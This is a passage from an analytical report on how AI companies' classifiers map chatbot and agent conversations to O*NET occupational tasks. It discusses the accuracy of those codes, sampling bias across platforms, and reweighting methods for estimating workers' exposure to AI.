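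The raters also chose labels without seeing the model's. For SOC major groups, the model matched the majority choice 85% of the time, and adding it to the panel did not significantly change overall agreement. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the categories. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which workers and their employers disagreed about the worker's detailed occupation 42% of the time.

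Microsoft used a stricter test, in which three of the researchers labelled conversations without seeing the model's answers. They used 95 conversations to adjust the prompts and kept 100 for the final test. For each conversation, they picked matching activities from 20 candidates for the user's side and another 20 for the AI's. The results are in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

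κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because most activities don't apply to any given chat. If two people each tick 5% of the activities at random, they agree on 90.5% of all activities. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47, and each person ticked just half of the activities the other ticked.

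Pairs of researchers reached kappas of 0.41 to 0.58, and the model reached slightly lower kappas of 0.34 to 0.53 with individual researchers, although raw agreement was well over 90% throughout. Judging how much of an activity the AI could handle, which feeds into the applicability score, was harder. On a six-point scale, the model's ratings differed from the researchers' by an average of 1.06 points for user goals and 1.23 for AI actions, compared with 1.94 for random ratings. Tomlinson and colleagues also report that two human annotators in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT reached a kappa of only 0.27 on a similar task. Because people agree so little, their ratings are not a firm standard for judging a model.

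Anthropic ran a second check without human readers. It grouped 2.8 million conversations into clusters, assigned the clusters to tasks, and compared the result with the conversation-by-conversation method. The correlation was at least 0.95 for major occupational groups, 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for tasks. The samples came from partly different weeks, and the second sample wasn't screened for work use, so classifier error doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Still, as in Google's results, agreement was much better on broad groups than on tasks.

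A correct task code can also correspond to an occupation that isn't the user's. In a 2026 survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing.

### Telling automation from augmentation

The Economic Index also labels how people work with Claude. Claude reads the conversation and chooses one of five patterns, or none if the pattern isn't clear. Two of them count as automation:

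- Directive: the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, with little further exchange.
- Feedback loop: the user mainly reports back what happened, for example by pasting in each new error message.

The other three count as augmentation:

- Task iteration: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
- Learning: the user wants an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to check work they have already done.

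In the first paper, 57% of conversations were classified as augmentation and 43% as automation. Human raters considered the chosen pattern the best one in 90.7% of 150 cases, but they checked only what happened in the chat. Handa and colleagues note that users may rework the answer elsewhere, so the true share of augmentation could be higher.

Google's researchers instead labeled use as task automation, partial drafting, review, ideation, or information retrieval. They counted a request as automation only if the user wanted the AI to carry out the task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. Automation made up less than 10% of use for non-routine cognitive work, such as analysis and design, and more than a quarter for routine cognitive work. Anthropic's figure for Claude.ai in November 2025 was 45% of all conversations. Different definitions could explain much of this gap. If a paralegal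 asks for a contract template and takes it away to fill in, the request would probably be directive under Anthropic's scheme but partial drafting under Google's. Google's model also labels whole clusters, which may mix several intentions. It is given the assigned occupation and task, so a wrong task code can lead to a wrong intent label.

Microsoft's researchers avoid the labels "automation" and "augmentation" and instead measure which activities AI assists with and which it performs. They use cash machines to show that neither label determines what happens to jobs. The machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of teller jobs rose because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them.

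### Comparing one release with the next

Anthropic has changed the Economic Index as its products have changed. After the first paper, the main steps were:

- September 2025: Anthropic added geographic breakdowns and its first figures on business use through the API.
- January 2026: Anthropic (2026) added five kinds of measure, covering skills, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, its success, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. The data came from November 2025.
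- March 2026: Anthropic (2026) built on these measures with a sample from 5 to 12 February.
- June 2026: Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produces, with more than 30 types of output. It also began to report chat together with Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, and kept the API separate.

The results of a seven-day sample depend on which week it covers. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes part of the fall to academic breaks. The drop was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points where they were not. Continuous sampling shows that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.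 Google's sample includes that day, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that tax questions may have inflated the figures for related occupations.

An occupation's measured share of AI use also depends on which product is measured. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, but some programmers had probably moved from chat to Claude Code, and these tasks' share of API traffic rose from 44% to 46% between August and November. A conversation is also no longer a consistent unit. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt, yet each counts as one conversation.

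Several of these changes can combine in the automation figures. Augmentation on Claude.ai went from 56% in the first wave to 47% in August 2025 and 52% in November, while automation went from 41% to 49% and then 45%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may explain the reversal. The first paper gave the starting shares as 57% and 43%. The shares in the later report are lower, probably because it keeps unlabelled conversations in the total. The labels may also have changed meaning. The June 2026 report's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user asking for an email to be made more casual. The first paper's definitions would treat this as task iteration, which counts as augmentation, though the example may just be loosely chosen.

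The classifier is itself a language model, so changes to it can also change the results. Handa and colleagues expect its accuracy to improve as models do. A better classifier would assign some conversations to different tasks even if people kept asking for the same things. To separate changes in the classifier from changes in use, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations. Without that comparison, a change of a few percentage points in an occupation's share between releases is weak evidence that anyone's work has changed.

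The table compares the four systems.

| | What the model labels | Categories | How an occupation comes in | In-house human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One conversation, one task | 19,530 O\*NET tasks | Through the task, split evenly if shared | 86% of task labels acceptable (150 conversations) |
| Microsoft | One conversation, with user and AI sides separate | 332 intermediate activities | Every occupation gets a score | Model–human kappa 0.34 to 0.53 (100 conversations) |
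| OpenAI | Messages | Intermediate activities | Needs a further step | Human–human kappa 0.27 |
| Google | Clusters with at least ten users | 1,016 occupation titles, then 18,797 tasks | Chosen before the task | 92.8% of occupation labels reasonable (120 clusters) |

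## How often is the code right?

Reviewers approved about 86% of Anthropic's and Google's task labels, but they judged only whether each label fit the text of a chat. The text seldom shows whether the label also fits the user's job. Bick and colleagues argue that this missing information distorts the usage figures that AI companies publish.

### An activity without its purpose

O\*NET tasks combine an activity with a purpose, so the same request can belong to different tasks in different jobs. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to analyse data for a research project. The chat belongs under one of the professor's main activities in O\*NET, "Research topics in area of expertise", which includes data analysis, brainstorming, building models and coordinating with co-authors. A classifier that has only the text may well choose "Analyze data to identify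 trends, relationships, or patterns". That task describes the request but isn't on the professors' list, so the usage would count towards other occupations.

Some classifiers' instructions make this more likely. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matches chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to O\*NET tasks. Its prompt has the model keep any task that shares a core skill with the chat, even if the subject differs. Without this rule, the model might reject good matches over their wording, because it works from a very brief summary. But a paralegal's editing often differs from a magazine editor's only in subject.

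Giving a model more text doesn't reliably make its codes more accurate. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which also codes public chats, reports that models have trouble ignoring misleading context and that accuracy tends to fall when the input includes the chatbot's replies.

The paralegal's contract can be miscoded in the same way. Suppose 1,000 paralegals each ask a chatbot to tidy a contract, and the classifier codes the requests in a hypothetical split, with 800 as "Edit written materials or documents" and 200 as preparing legal documents. O\*NET usually treats this kind of editing as part of drafting legal documents, not as a separate task, so the 800 requests go to occupations that list editing separately, such as editors. A table of usage by occupation would credit paralegals with at most a fifth of their own requests. Editors would get much of the rest, although no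 editor made any of them, and a retraining fund that followed the table would send money to publishing because of work done in law firms.

### What workers report instead

Bick and colleagues compared the published chat figures with their own survey, which asks workers for their occupation first, information the classifiers lack. Each of its four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, covered about 5,000 adults under 65, with or without a job. Workers typed in a job title and chose from suggested occupations. If they chose none, software offered them the five most likely codes. About 4% still found no match, and the researchers dropped them. The others reported performing an average of 4.7 of the ten O\*NET activities on their list, and AI users marked the ones AI helped with.

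The survey also has limits. It covers only each occupation's top ten activities. It counts how many workers use AI for an activity but not how often, so someone who edits with AI all day counts the same as someone who does it once a week. The respondents belong to a paid online panel and may be unusually comfortable with software, even after weighting to match official statistics on demographics and occupation. Adoption rates by activity in November 2025 correlate at 0.73 to 0.76 with those in the other waves, so the answers are repeatable, but people could be making the same mistakes every quarter.

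Bick and colleagues then grouped the survey data and the data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft into the same 332 intermediate activities and correlated the shares. They repeated this after merging the activities into 37 and then nine broader categories.

| Sources compared | 332 activities | 37 categories | 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
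| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

At the detailed level, no two sources correlate above 0.4. Use is also far more concentrated in the chat data than in the survey. The ten largest activities account for 53.0% of use in OpenAI's data, 46.0% in Anthropic's and 60.8% in Microsoft's, but 22.2% in the survey. The next table lists the largest activity in each source and the share of all AI use that each source assigns to it.

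| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | **15.1%** | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 0.5% | **16.7%** | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 3.5% | 0.7% | **23.2%** | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | **4.1%** | 43.0% |

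The three companies' largest activities all have generic titles that could describe part of almost any office job. The largest activity in the survey is a purpose that a manager might pursue by writing, analysing or brainstorming with a chatbot, and it hardly appears in the chat data.

### How much of the gap is miscoding?

The formula that Bick and colleagues use for chat counts offers a rough test. If a service's users did the same work as the whole workforce, adopted AI at the same rates, and received correct codes, then for any task *t*

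c<sub>t</sub> / s<sub>t</sub> = n<sub>t</sub> / n̄

where c is the task's share of chats, s is its share in the survey, n is the number of chats needed for one instance of the task, and n̄ is the average of n over all AI-assisted work. For editing in OpenAI's data, the left side is about 150, or at least 100 after allowing for rounding. Editing a document doesn't take a hundred times as many messages as other work, so most of this gap must come from the codes or from who the users are. It would take an enormous surplus of professional editors on ChatGPT to explain it without miscoding. For systems design in Anthropic's data the ratio is about eight. A service popular with programmers, who go back and forth with it many times, could produce that with every code correct.

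The survey is also an unreliable check, because it asks about "Edit written materials or documents" only if O\*NET ranks an activity of that kind among the top ten for the respondent's occupation. A paralegal who edits with AI every day would probably report it under legal documents. The 0.1% therefore measures only the AI-assisted work that counts as editing under O\*NET's categories, and the true amount of editing is surely much larger. OpenAI's classifier may be correct in labeling about 15% of chats as editing. The error comes when someone then uses O\*NET to infer an occupation from the editing.

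Differences in dates and method also inflate the disagreement. Bick and colleagues used Anthropic data released in March 2025, OpenAI data released in February 2026 and Microsoft data from 2024. They also had to convert Anthropic's tasks into activities, so they split each task's share of conversations equally among the occupations that include the task, then split each occupation's portion equally among the linked activities. A task with 3% of conversations that belongs to three occupations, with two linked activities in each, becomes six entries of 0.5%.

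The sources agree more on how the activities rank than on how large they are. Rank correlations run from 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies, and from 0.35 to 0.57 between each company and the survey. A single activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the total squared difference between the survey and each company. The codes may therefore be good enough for many of the smaller activities, but a formula that allocates money by usage would depend most on the few large ones.

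### People who use AI for someone else's job

A task code can be correct and still correspond to an occupation other than the user's. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) measured how often this happens on ChatGPT. They used more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users whose department or role OpenAI knew, and placed each user in one of eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing or sales. A model assigned each message one detailed work activity, using up to nine earlier messages as context. Chin and Richmond then compared the activity with O\*NET's description of the user's occupation.

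- Generic activities, which resemble work linked to most of the occupation groups, made up 61.5% of messages. Writing emails is an example.
- Activities that belong to the user's own occupation made up 21.8%.
- Activities that belong to another occupation made up 16.8%.

So the code matched the user's own occupation in about 22 messages out of 100. Among occupation-specific messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's work. The figure was 77% for customer experience staff, 75% for designers and 56% for legal staff. Engineering tasks made up 28% of designers' occupation-specific messages. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users in every major occupation succeeded at coding nearly as often as software engineers did. A working program is therefore weak evidence that the user was a programmer.

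Some of this crossover may come from where Chin and Richmond drew the boundaries. An activity counts as the user's own if O\*NET links it to their occupation, or if its wording is close enough to a linked activity (a similarity score of at least 0.80). "Create marketing materials" counts as marketing work, and it makes up a larger share of marketing-related messages among designers than in any other group outside marketing. Many designers would consider making a flyer to be design work. The study also leaves out occupation-specific messages that match none of the eight groups, such as messages about healthcare, which hides some crossover. A message can also contain several tasks, but the code records only the main one.

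A code that gets the user's occupation wrong could still correctly identify whose work may be displaced. Chin and Richmond describe a salesperson who used to hand a customer dataset to an analyst and now explores it alone. Coding that chat as analysts' work identifies the person who may have lost an assignment, but the researchers can't tell whether an analyst would otherwise have received the dataset. Among users with typical message volumes, crossover was more common in workspaces with two to five seats (18.9% of messages) than in those with more than a hundred (16.3%). One explanation they suggest is that small firms have no specialist to ask. Without the chatbot, such a firm might have hired a freelancer or left the data alone.

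### One code for a day's work

The pipelines that assign these codes were built around chats, in which a person asks and a model answers. An AI agent instead carries out a series of steps, using files, calendars and other software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and used the delegated workflow as its unit of analysis instead of the conversation.

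Suppose our paralegal asks an agent to read 300 supplier contracts, list the ones that renew automatically, draft notices ending ten of them and put the deadlines in the firm's calendar. Reading the contracts is paralegals' work, but drafting the notices might be a lawyer's and updating the calendar a legal secretary's. A method that gives each conversation one task code records only one of these. Microsoft's method could record all three but would give them equal weight, so entering ten dates would count as much as reading 300 contracts.

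Johnston and colleagues report a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once.

Measuring the size of conversations instead of counting them can also distort comparisons between occupations. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's and Codex's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of their output tokens, the units of text that models write. Token use also grows at different rates in different jobs. The median legal employee at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. If both had started at the same level, the researcher would have ended with about four times the legal employee's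 usage, regardless of changes in either group's workload. Anthropic (2026) found that a conversation matched to pharmacists' tasks uses about a twentieth of the tokens of one matched to statistical assistants' tasks.

Hours are no better a measure, because an agent hour can't be treated as an hour of some occupation's labour. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

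API traffic, which Anthropic (2026) describes as mostly business use, splits work into many requests. Suppose the law firm replaces the paralegal's agent with a program that cuts each of the 300 contracts into twelve clauses and sends each clause separately with an instruction to find a renewal date. One session becomes 3,600 requests. No person typed them, so there is no user whose occupation a code could match. If the firm bought the program from a vendor, the API account belongs to a software company.

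*How are AI agents used?* (2026) instead classifies the tools that agents can call. It matches 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, to O\*NET tasks through a tree much like Anthropic's. The matches show what kinds of work agents are equipped to do, but the purpose of the work is still missing, because a document-editing tool is as useful to an editor as to a paralegal.

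### Finding out the user's job

The simplest remedy is to classify chats by activity and not assign them to occupations. Bick and colleagues suggest that chat data may suit a framework of basic activities, such as writing, better than O\*NET's detailed tasks. Earlier waves of their survey asked about such activities and found that writing was the most common, in line with OpenAI's logs. Users give up no further privacy, since the classifier needs only the text it already processes. But the results can't show which occupations use AI, and broad categories don't remove every disagreement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares correlate at 0.94 across nine categories, while Microsoft's remain far from both.

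Companies could also ask users what they do. Anthropic did this in its 2026 survey and linked each person's answers to up to 20 of their sessions. Someone still has to convert the answers into occupation codes. In another Anthropic survey, a model inferred occupation and career stage from free-form replies, and Anthropic could establish career stage for only about half of the respondents. Linking a person's job to what they typed also reduces their privacy, and a rare occupation may be enough to identify them. Anthropic therefore merged occupations with few respondents into others with similar exposure before publishing some of its results, so workers in small occupations lose the specific code needed to pay them.

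A third option is to get the user's occupation from the employer. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used job titles from the administrative records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and run. Its sample has 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations. Linking accounts to job titles supplies the purpose missing from a message. If a user is recorded as a paralegal, for example, a request to edit a contract is legal work. Job titles also supply information about occupation that the text can't, because documentation, communication and technical tasks made up much of the use in every role. Even among finance or marketing staff, finance or marketing tasks did not outweigh them.

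The job titles are incomplete, however, and Chatterji and colleagues have them for only one point in time, so a paralegal who has been promoted may be listed under the wrong one. They grouped titles into broad classes and published only aggregate results, and no researcher read individual messages. They don't know how many people in each role have no account or never use it, so they can't calculate adoption by occupation. The data also don't include work done on personal accounts.

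Chin and Richmond went further in linking accounts. They took people's roles from ChatGPT Business, another employer product, and messages from the same people's individual accounts. They used a model to classify the messages and read none themselves. But a person who keeps a separate individual account may not expect anyone to attach a workplace role to it, and picking out the work-related messages means processing the private ones too.

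A company could instead infer the job from past use. Johnston and colleagues labelled each Codex user a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user, according to their most common type of request over 30 days. In a small check against personnel records at OpenAI, this method labelled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers. Agreement was far higher than for detailed codes, but the method would put lawyers, paralegals and editors in the same class. It also requires a month of each person's history.

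Privacy rules also limit the data that outsiders get. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which tests a theory of automation on Anthropic's figures, counts 3,364 O\*NET tasks with conversations attached. For 1,066 of them, the release labels every conversation "filtered", probably because too few people were involved to publish how they used Claude. The paper treats those tasks as manual, so almost a third of the tasks with recorded Claude use are counted as tasks that AI doesn't do. Outsiders can't correct this without the underlying chats. A worker who disputed a code would face the same obstacle, because Anthropic's analysts see only grouped results and Google's pipeline discards the full text of a chat after summarizing it.

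## Whose work do the logs leave out?

Even if every conversation had the right occupation code, a company's logs would cover only the people who use its service, and those people are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut describe how this affects usage-based measures of exposure and how much of the error researchers can remove.

### The representation ratio

An occupation's representation ratio is its share of a service's conversations divided by its share of employment:

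ψ<sub>k,p</sub> = f<sub>p</sub>(k) / f(k)

Here f<sub>p</sub>(k) is the share of conversations on platform *p* that the classifier assigns to occupation *k*, and f(k) is the occupation's share of US jobs. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The table gives this ratio for the February 2026 release of Claude data. Yin and Ogut treat API traffic as enterprise use.

| Major group | Share of US jobs | Claude.ai | Ratio | Claude API | Ratio |
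|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.53 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.80 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Legal | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.75 | 0.2% | 0.25 |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

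Researchers often combine conversation shares with ratings of what AI can do. With true exposure E<sub>k</sub> as the time-weighted average of an occupation's task ratings, Yin and Ogut write the score that a platform's data produces as

E<sub>k,p</sub> = ψ<sub>k,p</sub> × E<sub>k</sub> + η<sub>k,p</sub> + u<sub>k,p</sub>

The first term is true exposure scaled by the representation ratio. The second, η, is task selection, because people may bring some parts of their job to the chatbot far more often than others. The third, u, is random noise.

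Suppose paralegals and programmers each spend half their time on tasks AI can do completely and half on tasks it can't do at all, so both have a true exposure of 0.5. If 80% of each group's conversations concern the tasks AI can do, then without noise the score is the ratio times 0.8.

| | Paralegals | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Representation ratio | 0.75 | 9.5 |
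| True exposure × ratio | 0.38 | 4.75 |
| Added by task selection (η) | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Score from usage data | 0.60 | 7.60 |

The programmers' score is almost thirteen times the paralegals', although AI can do exactly as much of either job.

A larger sample reduces only random error. If Anthropic sampled a hundred times as many conversations, its estimate of computing's share would be more precise, but it would stay at about 32% instead of moving closer to 3.4%. The bias would remain because the occupations overrepresented on the platform are often the ones whose tasks AI can do. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) calls Google's study the largest of its kind, but that study still covers only Google's users.

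### What else goes into the ratio

Yin and Ogut treat the ratio as a measure of who uses a platform, but the conversation shares come from task codes, not users' job titles. Management occupations account for 7.1% of US jobs and 4.3% of Claude.ai conversations, a ratio of 0.6, so managers look underrepresented. But managers make up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's linked survey, which would give a ratio of about 3. The respondents may not be typical of Claude's users, but giving managers more weight because of the 0.6 ratio could easily make the estimate less accurate.

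The ratio also reflects real differences in AI use. In the late-2024 waves of the worker survey run by Bick and colleagues, 54.7% of computing workers had used generative AI at work, compared with 9.6% of food preparation workers. Adoption therefore differs nearly sixfold, while Claude.ai conversations per job differ about 120-fold. The survey predates the Claude figures by more than a year, so the comparison is rough, but adoption clearly explains only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from how often each user chats, which service they choose and how the classifier codes their requests.

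One of the paper's headline figures calls for caution. No platform measure has a rank correlation above 0.33 with occupations' shares of employment. (The text gives this result for detailed occupations, but a figure note gives it for the 22 major groups.) A usage share would match employment only if every worker used the service equally, and nobody expects cooks to use it as much as programmers do. The highest value, 0.33, is for Microsoft Copilot, whose applicability score isn't a share of use. Reported AI use at work is a more informative comparison, and no platform measure has a correlation above 0.41 with it.

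### Changes between releases and services

An occupation's measured exposure to AI can depend on which release of the data a researcher uses. Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by their share of Claude conversations in each of Anthropic's five releases and divided each ranking into quarters. Between the first release, from December 2024, and the fifth, from February 2026, 41.8% of 689 occupations moved to a different quarter, and 4.4% moved by two or more. These shifts occurred even though the two rankings were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

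Part of this movement is probably chance, since an occupation near a boundary needs only a few extra conversations to cross it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, when there was no major product launch, 14.5% of occupations changed quarters, compared with 37.3% between February and August 2025, when Claude Code arrived. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference mostly to changes in who used Claude, but the earlier period was also twice as long and brought a new model, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best. Their figures for the computing share are also inconsistent. In the text, the share rises from 28% to 36% and then falls to 32%, but an appendix table starts it at 37%, close to the figure Anthropic first published.

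The mix of tasks within an occupation changes too. In a third of the 403 occupations that the researchers could compare, the rankings of tasks by conversation share in August 2025 and February 2026 had a correlation of 0.7 or less.

Differences between services are even larger. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that coding help has fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. Computing tasks make up 32% of conversations on Claude.ai. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI's include personal requests and use different categories, but different categories alone probably don't explain the sevenfold gap.

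The fall in writing's share is also hard to interpret. If people sent as many writing requests as before and all other requests nearly doubled, writing's share would drop from 34% to 21%, even though people were using AI for writers' work as much as before. Even data from two channels of the same company can lead to opposite conclusions. When Yin and Ogut replaced consumer Claude data with API data, the estimated effect on employment changed sign.

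### Reweighting to the workforce

Since both the conversation shares and the employment shares are public, researchers can divide the representation ratio back out:

E<sub>k,p</sub> / ψ<sub>k,p</sub> = E<sub>k</sub> + η<sub>k,p</sub> / ψ<sub>k,p</sub> + u<sub>k,p</sub> / ψ<sub>k,p</sub>

In the invented example, dividing by the ratio gives paralegals 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 and programmers 7.60 / 9.5 = 0.80. The two scores are equal again, as they should be, but both are still too high. People bring mainly the AI-friendly half of their job to the chatbot, and dividing by the ratio doesn't correct for that.

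Yin and Ogut applied the correction to a score that Massenkoff and McCrory built at Anthropic in 2026 from the Eloundou exposure ratings and Claude usage. Before reweighting, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest. Statistical assistants fell 340 places, customer service representatives rose 145 and office clerks rose 132.

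The paper interprets the new ranking as exposure in the workforce instead of exposure among Claude's users, and it does look more like a list of people with reason to worry. However, the formula should give the exposure of a typical worker, which doesn't depend on how many workers there are. The top three occupations are all very large, which suggests that the reweighted score also rises with an occupation's size. If the original score is a plain usage share, f<sub>p</sub>(k), dividing it by f<sub>p</sub>(k) / f(k) leaves only f(k), the occupation's share of employment, which doesn't reflect AI use at all.

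Dividing by a very small ratio also magnifies random error. Transportation workers have a ratio of about 0.02, so the correction multiplies any random error in their score by about 45. If a release contains no conversations for an occupation, the ratio is zero and the corrected score can't be calculated.

Yin and Ogut present the raw and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect of exposure on employment. This requires what they call a maintained ordering condition: task selection within occupations must bias the estimate in the same direction as the selection of occupations onto the platform, without reversing the order of the two estimates. They find this plausible because early users would come from the most suitable occupations and also choose the most rewarding tasks. Nobody can check the condition yet, because that would take data on how a representative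 sample of workers divide their time, in the same task categories that the platforms use.

Even if the condition holds, the true value doesn't seem guaranteed to lie between the raw and reweighted scores. In the example, programmers are overrepresented and their conversations lean towards tasks AI can do, so both kinds of selection inflate the score. Reweighting corrects only the first, which lowers the score from 7.60 to 0.80, still above the true exposure of 0.50. The true value would fall between the two scores if task selection lowered the score and was the smaller error. The researchers' condition concerns regression estimates, not single scores, but the same problem arises wherever the two biases are roughly additive.

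Reweighting also doesn't correct classification errors. If a paralegal's contract is classified as an editor's work, reweighting changes how much weight editors get but still counts the contract as theirs.

### Workers in no company's logs

Reweighting gives underrepresented occupations more weight, but it assumes that the few members who use the service represent the rest. Many workers don't use any chatbot. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. That figure includes retired people and students, so the rate among workers may differ, but about half of adults wouldn't appear in any chat log.

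Workers missing from the logs tend to be worse off. Yin and Ogut combined Claude's conversation shares with census data on who works in each occupation. The resulting workforce over-represents people in well-paid occupations and people with degrees, and under-represents occupations with many disabled or Black workers. Workers in personal care, food preparation and building maintenance are economically vulnerable and barely appear in the data. Yin and Ogut also tested whether fifteen characteristics, from wages to smoking, are related differently to the Claude ranking than to the workforce ranking. Five differed at the 5% level, but none remained significant after a strict correction for running fifteen tests. The pay and education results follow directly from the occupational shares and are better supported than the health results.

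One company's logs also leave out work done with another company's AI. Among 1,785 at-work users in the late-2024 survey, 73% used ChatGPT, 46% Gemini and 12% Claude, with some naming several. Claude's logs left out about seven in eight of them. The survey also found that 40% used AI embedded in other software, where they may never see a chat window. OpenAI's public data on individual use cover only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage themselves. A paralegal whose firm provides ChatGPT isn't in that dataset, though OpenAI reports on organisations separately.

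Logs capture even less of the work done with open-weight models. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, studied over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. According to *How people really use AI* (2025), a summary of that study, open models were on course to reach about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. The figure doesn't cover AI use elsewhere, and OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group. *State of AI*, the venture capital firm a16z's page on the same study, describes role-play as dominant across models, which would be unlikely in a sample of office work. OpenRouter's figures would also miss a law firm that runs an open model on its own computers to keep client papers private.

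Displaced workers matter most for compensation, but the representation ratio can miss their departure completely. The same layoffs can leave the ratio unchanged, raise it or lower it. Suppose 100 paralegals each have ten work conversations a week with AI, and their firms then lay off 40 of them because of AI. Weekly conversations fall from 1,000 to 600. If nothing else in the economy changes, paralegals' shares of conversations and of employment both drop by about 40%, and the ratio stays the same. If the remaining 60 take over all the conversations, the ratio rises by two thirds, and paralegals look like enthusiastic adopters. If the firms instead give the work to a software vendor's automated system and the remaining paralegals stop using chat, the ratio falls towards zero.

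### Pooling logs and asking workers

Combining data from a handful of platforms doesn't solve the problem that each company sees only its own users. Yin and Ogut show that an average over several platforms has the same form as a single platform's score, with an averaged ratio in place of the original one. The average would match true exposure only if that ratio equalled 1 for every occupation and there were also no task selection, and a handful of platforms can't bring the ratio to 1 for hundreds of occupations. Mixing Claude.ai with Claude's API, for example, leaves computing at between 32% and 52% whatever the weights, and transportation at 0.2%.

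Pooling helps more when the platforms' errors differ. If two platforms have equal weights and equally variable ratios, averaging their ratios multiplies the variance by (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between the ratios. Claude's measures correlate with those from Copilot, ChatGPT and the worker survey at 0.43 to 0.79. If the ratios were correlated about that strongly, pooling two platforms would remove between 10% and 29% of the variance. Pooling would require the companies to publish in common categories, but according to *Where can AI be used?*, OpenAI also uses 24 of its own.

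Researchers outside the companies have begun to pool conversations. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, formerly of the MIT Media Lab. It combines seven existing datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. Together they contain 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people using 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, between 2023 and 2025. Reuel complains that no independent source exists to corroborate what companies publish. The Observatory can be used to check broad patterns of use, but it would average only about 28 conversations for each of the 867 detailed occupations, even if all of them concerned work.

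Public collections are also selective. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on ShareChat, which contains only conversations that users chose to share publicly. Of its 129,584 conversations, 94,086 come from ChatGPT and 911 from Claude, and the study left Claude out of its main comparison because the data format was incompatible. A paralegal is unlikely to post a client's contract online, so confidential work is probably scarcer in ShareChat than in the companies' logs. A recruited panel avoids some of this selection. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a US panel of 73,852 people shared over a year. The researchers can compare groups of panel members, such as by age or parenthood, and could also ask members of a panel like this for their job titles. The panel still covers only one service and people willing to share their chats.

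Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how outside groups, such as the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyse Claude conversations. This makes Anthropic's findings easier to check, but the data still cover only Claude users.

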